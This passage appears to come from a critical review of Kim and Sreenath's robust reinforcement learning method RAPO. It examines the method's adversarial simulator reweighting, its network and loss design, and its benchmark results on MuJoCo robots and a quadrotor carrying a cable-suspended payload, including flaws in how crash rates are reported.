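A budget for the choice of simulator suits errors that last a whole run, such as an icy floor, because the adversary needs to choose them only once. In training, however, Kim and Sreenath sample the simulator separately for each transition, so the adversary can still combine one simulator's friction at one step with another's at the next. They acknowledge that most of their tests keep the physics fixed within a run and therefore do not match a rectangular set.

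They argue that methods like Pinto and colleagues' miss some disturbances because they search only a limited family of them, and that the dual form avoids this. But the dual form describes the same adversary as the original problem. If the collection has sixteen simulators, the tilt can only reweight the sixteen next states they produce.

The network's contribution is also uncertain. It is meant to replace a search for η at every state and action, yet the printed algorithm still corrects each prediction by bisection. When Kim and Sreenath removed the network and relied on the search alone, robustness fell. They attribute this to running too few iterations, but bisection halves the interval each time, so 20 iterations narrow it about a million-fold. The loss in the main text is also flawed, because it trains the network to lower an estimate of the worst case that includes the term −ε/η. This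 term falls without limit as η approaches zero, where the adversary changes nothing. A version in the appendix avoids the problem by omitting the term.

### Comparisons between the methods

Kim and Sreenath compared their method, RAPO, with PPO, PPO with domain randomization, EPOpt, and Pinto and colleagues' method. Domain randomization trains on randomly varied simulators without giving the harder ones extra weight. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, they varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. They treated scales from 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range and used five seeds.

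Within the training range, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, and with domain randomization they still fell, but more slowly. Pinto and colleagues' method was unstable, and EPOpt's policies were cautious. RAPO's returns declined modestly but stayed high, and the pattern was similar on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Friction above the normal value made no difference, so the friction test was easier than its range suggests.

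They also tested a quadrotor carrying a payload on a cable. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the changed environment, the payload weighed 0.5 kg, almost twice as much as the quadrotor, and the cable was 1 m long. Random forces and torques could also be twice as large as in training.

| Method | Error in training range (cm) | Error after the change (cm) | Crashes after the change |
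|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

EPOpt did slightly better than Pinto and colleagues' adversary after the change and slightly worse before it. But domain randomization crashed less often than either and had an error close to EPOpt's. Most of EPOpt's advantage over PPO in this test could therefore have come from varying the simulators, and little from focusing on the worst runs.

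Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates are based on 20 runs, but 12 and 16 percent of 20 are not whole numbers. Even if RAPO did have no crashes in 20 runs, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent. With 100 runs per method, the difference between 16 and 25 percent could still be due to chance. The errors include only runs without a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were.

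RAPO's improvement over PPO is large enough to take seriously, but the KL budgets do not explain it, because reweighting the training simulators cannot produce a payload heavier than any of them contains. The policy handled conditions outside its uncertainty set, as did the policy that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained without varying the mass.

EPOpt trains on many simulators, so its results do not show how training with CVaR on a single nominal model would compare with training against an explicit adversary. Neither Chow and colleagues nor Granados and Pacheco made that comparison.

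RAPO's robustness requires extra computation. Kim and Sreenath gave every method the same number of training runs and networks of the same size, but RAPO also simulates additional next states for each recorded step, 16 in many of the tests. EPOpt and domain randomization don't need these, although EPOpt discards most of its runs. Increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 raised RAPO's normalized return from 0.65 to 0.73 on Walker2d and from 0.50 to 0.62 on Ant, and using 32 made little further difference. Every run in those tests finished within 45 minutes, but they give no times for the other methods.
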